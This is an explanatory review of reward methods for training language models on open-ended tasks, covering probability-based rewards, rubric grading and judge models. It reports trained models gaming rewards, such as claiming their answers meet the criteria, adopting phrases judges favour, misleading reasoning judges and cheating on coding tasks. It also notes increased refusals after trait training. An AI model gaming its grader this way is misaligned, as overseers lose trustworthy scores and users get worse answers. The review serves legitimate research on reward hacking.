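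*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reduced this sensitivity by averaging the answer's token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In its example, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one line of reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products differ by a factor of five, but the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. An unexpected synonym therefore lowers the average only slightly, but the same can be true of a decisive mistake. If a ten-token answer contains the word "not", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.01 and every other token 0.95, the average is still 0.86.

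RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so the model gets no reward for answers it would have guessed anyway. Yu, Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematics questions from General-Reasoner's collection. The model averaged 53.6% over seven tests, compared with 52.6% for rule-based rewards, 52.0% for General-Reasoner and 49.4% for their reproduction of VeriFree. The advantage over rule-based rewards was larger for a Llama model, which scored 42.3% compared with 38.5%.

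Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARL* that such rewards still push a model towards the exact wording of the reference. DARL adds a bonus when the model's own answer has a somewhat lower average token probability than the reference answer after the same reasoning. If the gap is small, the two answers probably agree in substance, so the bonus encourages variety. The bonus disappears when the gap exceeds a limit, which rises as the model becomes more confident in the reference answer.

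With Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3% on six reasoning tests and RLPR averaged 50.0%. Seven-eighths of that difference came from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Their answers are whole numbers, which leave little room for alternative wording, so DARL's benefit there probably came from more varied reasoning. Writing tasks suit DARL's purpose better, and on those Huang, Lin and colleagues report an average gain of 3.35 points, as scored by a 7-billion-parameter critic model.

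Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, address a different weakness, that every token in a response receives the same credit. They reward each response according to the logarithm of the reference answer's probability. They then show the model the correct answer and measure the probability of each token in its working, compared with the probability under the original model, which hasn't seen the answer. Tokens that the answer makes more likely receive extra credit. The adjustment can't turn a reward into a penalty, which keeps training stable. They compared average scores for small Qwen2.5 models trained on the same data:

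| Reward | Mathematics and science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Right or wrong | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Likelihood of the reference answer | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| Likelihood, with separate credit for each token | 34.0% | 37.0% |

The likelihood reward helped only on general knowledge. More than half of the last gain in mathematics and science came from one 40-problem contest.

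Apart from DARL's writing test, nearly all this evidence comes from questions with definite answers. The probability a model assigns to one letter of condolence is very weak evidence of whether a different letter is good.

### Scoring a response against a rubric

A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller questions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

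The rubric for this question has seven criteria. A judge model decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion. In training, Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. With those weights, two imaginary answers would score as follows:

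| Criterion | Weight | Short answer, 150 mEq | Long answer, 500 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood readings | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the acidity reading | 0.3 | No | Yes |
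| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The long answer recommends more than three times the reference dose but earns a much higher reward, because its scores on the other criteria outweigh the dosing error.

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, and trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They tested the medical model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Their best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score from 1 to 10. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's scores without a rubric. In a smaller experiment, they trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

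| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubric still benefited from a reference answer when a model was writing the criteria, but not when the judge was applying them. A rubric written without one did hardly better than a judge that had only the reference answer. Removing the criteria about pitfalls did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models have trouble predicting which mistakes matter.

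GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the final HealthBench answers, so these gains may partly reflect training toward whatever this grader scores highly, rather than better answers. The relative gain was at most 7% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't have this problem.

Developers have since applied rubrics to longer work. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that write research reports. A judge scores each report from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and the weighted average makes up half of the reward. The rest comes from scores for format, citations and use of search tools. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), using verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions has worked better than using either alone.

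### Models that grade their own work

A model can also judge its own outputs during training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this approach in Kimi K2, an open model released in July 2025. Moonshot says it combined verifiable rewards with a self-critique reward, for which the model evaluated its own outputs against rubrics. The company presents this as a way to extend training to open-ended work. Readers can't tell from Kimi K2's published test scores how much the self-grading contributed, because the model learned from both kinds of reward.

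In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes a rubric along with its answer and earns part of its reward for following that rubric. On its own, this reward would not distinguish demanding criteria from easy ones, so the model could write a few trivial criteria and meet them all. The method therefore adds a reward for meeting a separate rubric that the model did not write. This is meant to encourage the model to write useful criteria, since following them could also help it satisfy the separate rubric.

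### OpenAI's test of beneficial traits

Rubrics can also cover behavior, such as admitting a mistake or avoiding an unnecessary risk. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on such behavior carries over to situations outside the training data. Unusually, OpenAI ran the study within a realistic training mixture.

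Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model write conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 areas such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a user preparing a blog post asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier is real. The criteria require the model to withdraw the claim plainly and invent no new citations.

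They then trained two models with the same amount of computing power, one on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data and the other on that data with 5% replaced by the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety, honesty and usefulness in health, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and its decline was significant on three.

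Another version tested transfer more strictly by using only health conversations for the 5%. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On one of them, which measures how often a model avoids cheating on programming tasks it can't complete honestly, the score rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. In the opposite test, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health evaluations.

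When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. Exposure to the conversations alone was therefore not enough to produce the gains. The model did become more cautious, refusing 23.9% of the requests in the safety evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

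This is good evidence that rewards on open-ended conversations can change behavior well beyond the subjects in training, but weaker evidence about skill. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, honesty in a health conversation and honesty about a failed program may depend on the same tendency. Legal strategy and medical diagnosis, however, require different knowledge. The average gain was also smaller, at 3.6 points, on 16 evaluations that used data from real users.

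The model's scores rose on some tests of skill, from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA. If these gains recur in repeated runs, they are examples of transfer from open-ended training to checkable tasks, whereas AI companies are betting on transfer in the opposite direction. Yin and colleagues similarly found that training on chat prompts with a reward model improved performance in mathematics.

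### Learning to please the grader

The main objection to all these rewards is that they invite reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias might favor long answers, flattery or a model's praise of its own work. Training can raise the score by increasing this bias while true quality stays the same or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's at regular intervals. A fixed difference in generosity between the judges can't explain one score rising while the other falls, because the two scores would then rise and fall together.

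Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this kind of comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini, the judge from *Rubrics as Rewards*, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the responses again. Every 25 steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many all three stronger models rejected:

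| Training judge | Subject | Rejected early in training | Rejected late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the apparent new progress was false. The judge often gave full credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, never stated the required point, or just mentioned the right general topic. HealthBench scores rose until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

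*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes other models that learned to earn high rubric scores by including statements that their responses were correct or met the criteria. After 600 steps of one run, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, and these identical rubric scores gave GRPO nothing to learn from on those prompts.

### Faults in the rubric

A perfect judge would still give the 500 mEq answer 0.81, because the judge only applies the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem in practice when they had the panel of three leading models compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model. The panel rated the trained model better on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but rated the original better on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness,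 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

The likely cause is that it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. These rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% to avoiding faults or being correct. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and they ran each version of the training only once.

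*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the cause more directly. It trained Qwen3 models on medical rubrics and compared two measures, both from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were:

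| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary rubric rewards | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the model trained on ordinary rubrics wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Cutting answers by 42% did not change appropriateness, so length alone did not explain the decline.

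ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit for an error such as delaying urgent care. In the bicarbonate example, one group might hold the four criteria about assessing the patient, with a weight of 2.7, and another the three about treatment, with a weight of 2.6. The answer with the wrong dose would lose all its treatment credit, lowering its reward from 0.81 to 0.51. The short, safe answer would stay at 0.49, so grouping nearly closes the gap, but the answer with the wrong dose still scores higher. A failure clause about dangerous doses wouldn't change this, because the treatment group has already failed.

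ProRubric recovered over a third of the lost appropriateness, but the model still scored well below its starting level. ProRubric also had little advantage in general performance over the simpler method of imitating good responses. It averaged 46.9 across seven tests of writing, dialogue, medicine and science, compared with 45.0 for imitation.

Another proposed repair, *RubricArmor* (2026), tries to correct faulty rubrics before training starts. Rubric Dropout instead hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies from step to step.

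### How far human judgment supports the graders

These studies don't directly compare graders with doctors during training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, physicians wrote the appropriateness criteria, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts and found that it agreed with them about as much as experts agree with one another, but the experts did not assess the model over the course of training.

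The choice of grader can reverse a result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had two models compare answers without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model's answers. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90.3% of pairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 1.2%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model's answers, so rubric training doesn't make all open-ended work look worse.

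Direct human ratings are few but more encouraging. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blind comparison in which people preferred a model trained on open-ended tasks 50.7% of the time and the original model 8.7% of the time, with the rest ties. Four model judges favored the same model. The human raters were not experts, so they could have missed a confident error in a medical answer.

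In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the three authors rated 150 responses, nearly all from situations in which a model could exploit a user. A model judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.786 against 0.807, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge only evaluated finished responses and did not supply the training reward, so training did not directly reward the models for misleading it.

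*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) is about software that repeatedly revises an agent to raise its score from a judge model. The agent's score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because it had adopted phrases that the judge scored highly. The researchers also tried to improve another judge, which graded code quality, by rewriting its instructions six times and comparing its grades with expert labels for 54 software projects. They concluded that refining the instructions was not enough, because instructions may have too little effect on a judge's grades, or none.

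### Whether better graders solve the problem

Supporters of open-ended rewards can reply that graders will improve along with the models they train, because graders are language models too. Mahmoud and colleagues' results offer the clearest support. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, false credit stopped growing, and HealthBench scores kept improving until the end of training. Overall quality, as judged without a rubric, still declined, but by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. The remaining decline suggests that developers need better rubrics as well as better judges.

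Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are more reliable for training other models. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, and used those judges to train other models. Judges that scored immediately failed in the usual way, giving the trained models higher scores as GPT-OSS-120B's scores for them fell. Models trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from both their judges and GPT-OSS-120B.

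But when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the models had learned a way to mislead the judges. It worked on both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, which grades a newer version of the Arena-Hard test than the one Yin and colleagues used. In the newer version's creative writing section, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This training run would have counted as a success under the usual comparison with a stronger judge.

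Liu and colleagues had also found little difference between the two kinds of judge when comparing their scores with GPT-OSS-120B's on a fixed set of responses. As with model-based verifiers, a good result on such a test doesn't show that a judge will remain reliable in training, so developers need to test judges in training runs and have people read the results.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that uses only the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't depend on another judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, let it write responses, and measure how much less likely those responses would be without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of their peak, even when the training reward was still rising. Developers could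 use it to decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

Most of the favorable evidence comes from judges much larger than the models they trained. For example, the judge GPT-OSS-120B has about 17 times as many parameters as the model it trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A company training its strongest model doesn't have this advantage, since the best available judge may be an earlier version of the same model. A much larger judge can also still be misled, as Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model did to a judge with 15 times as many parameters.
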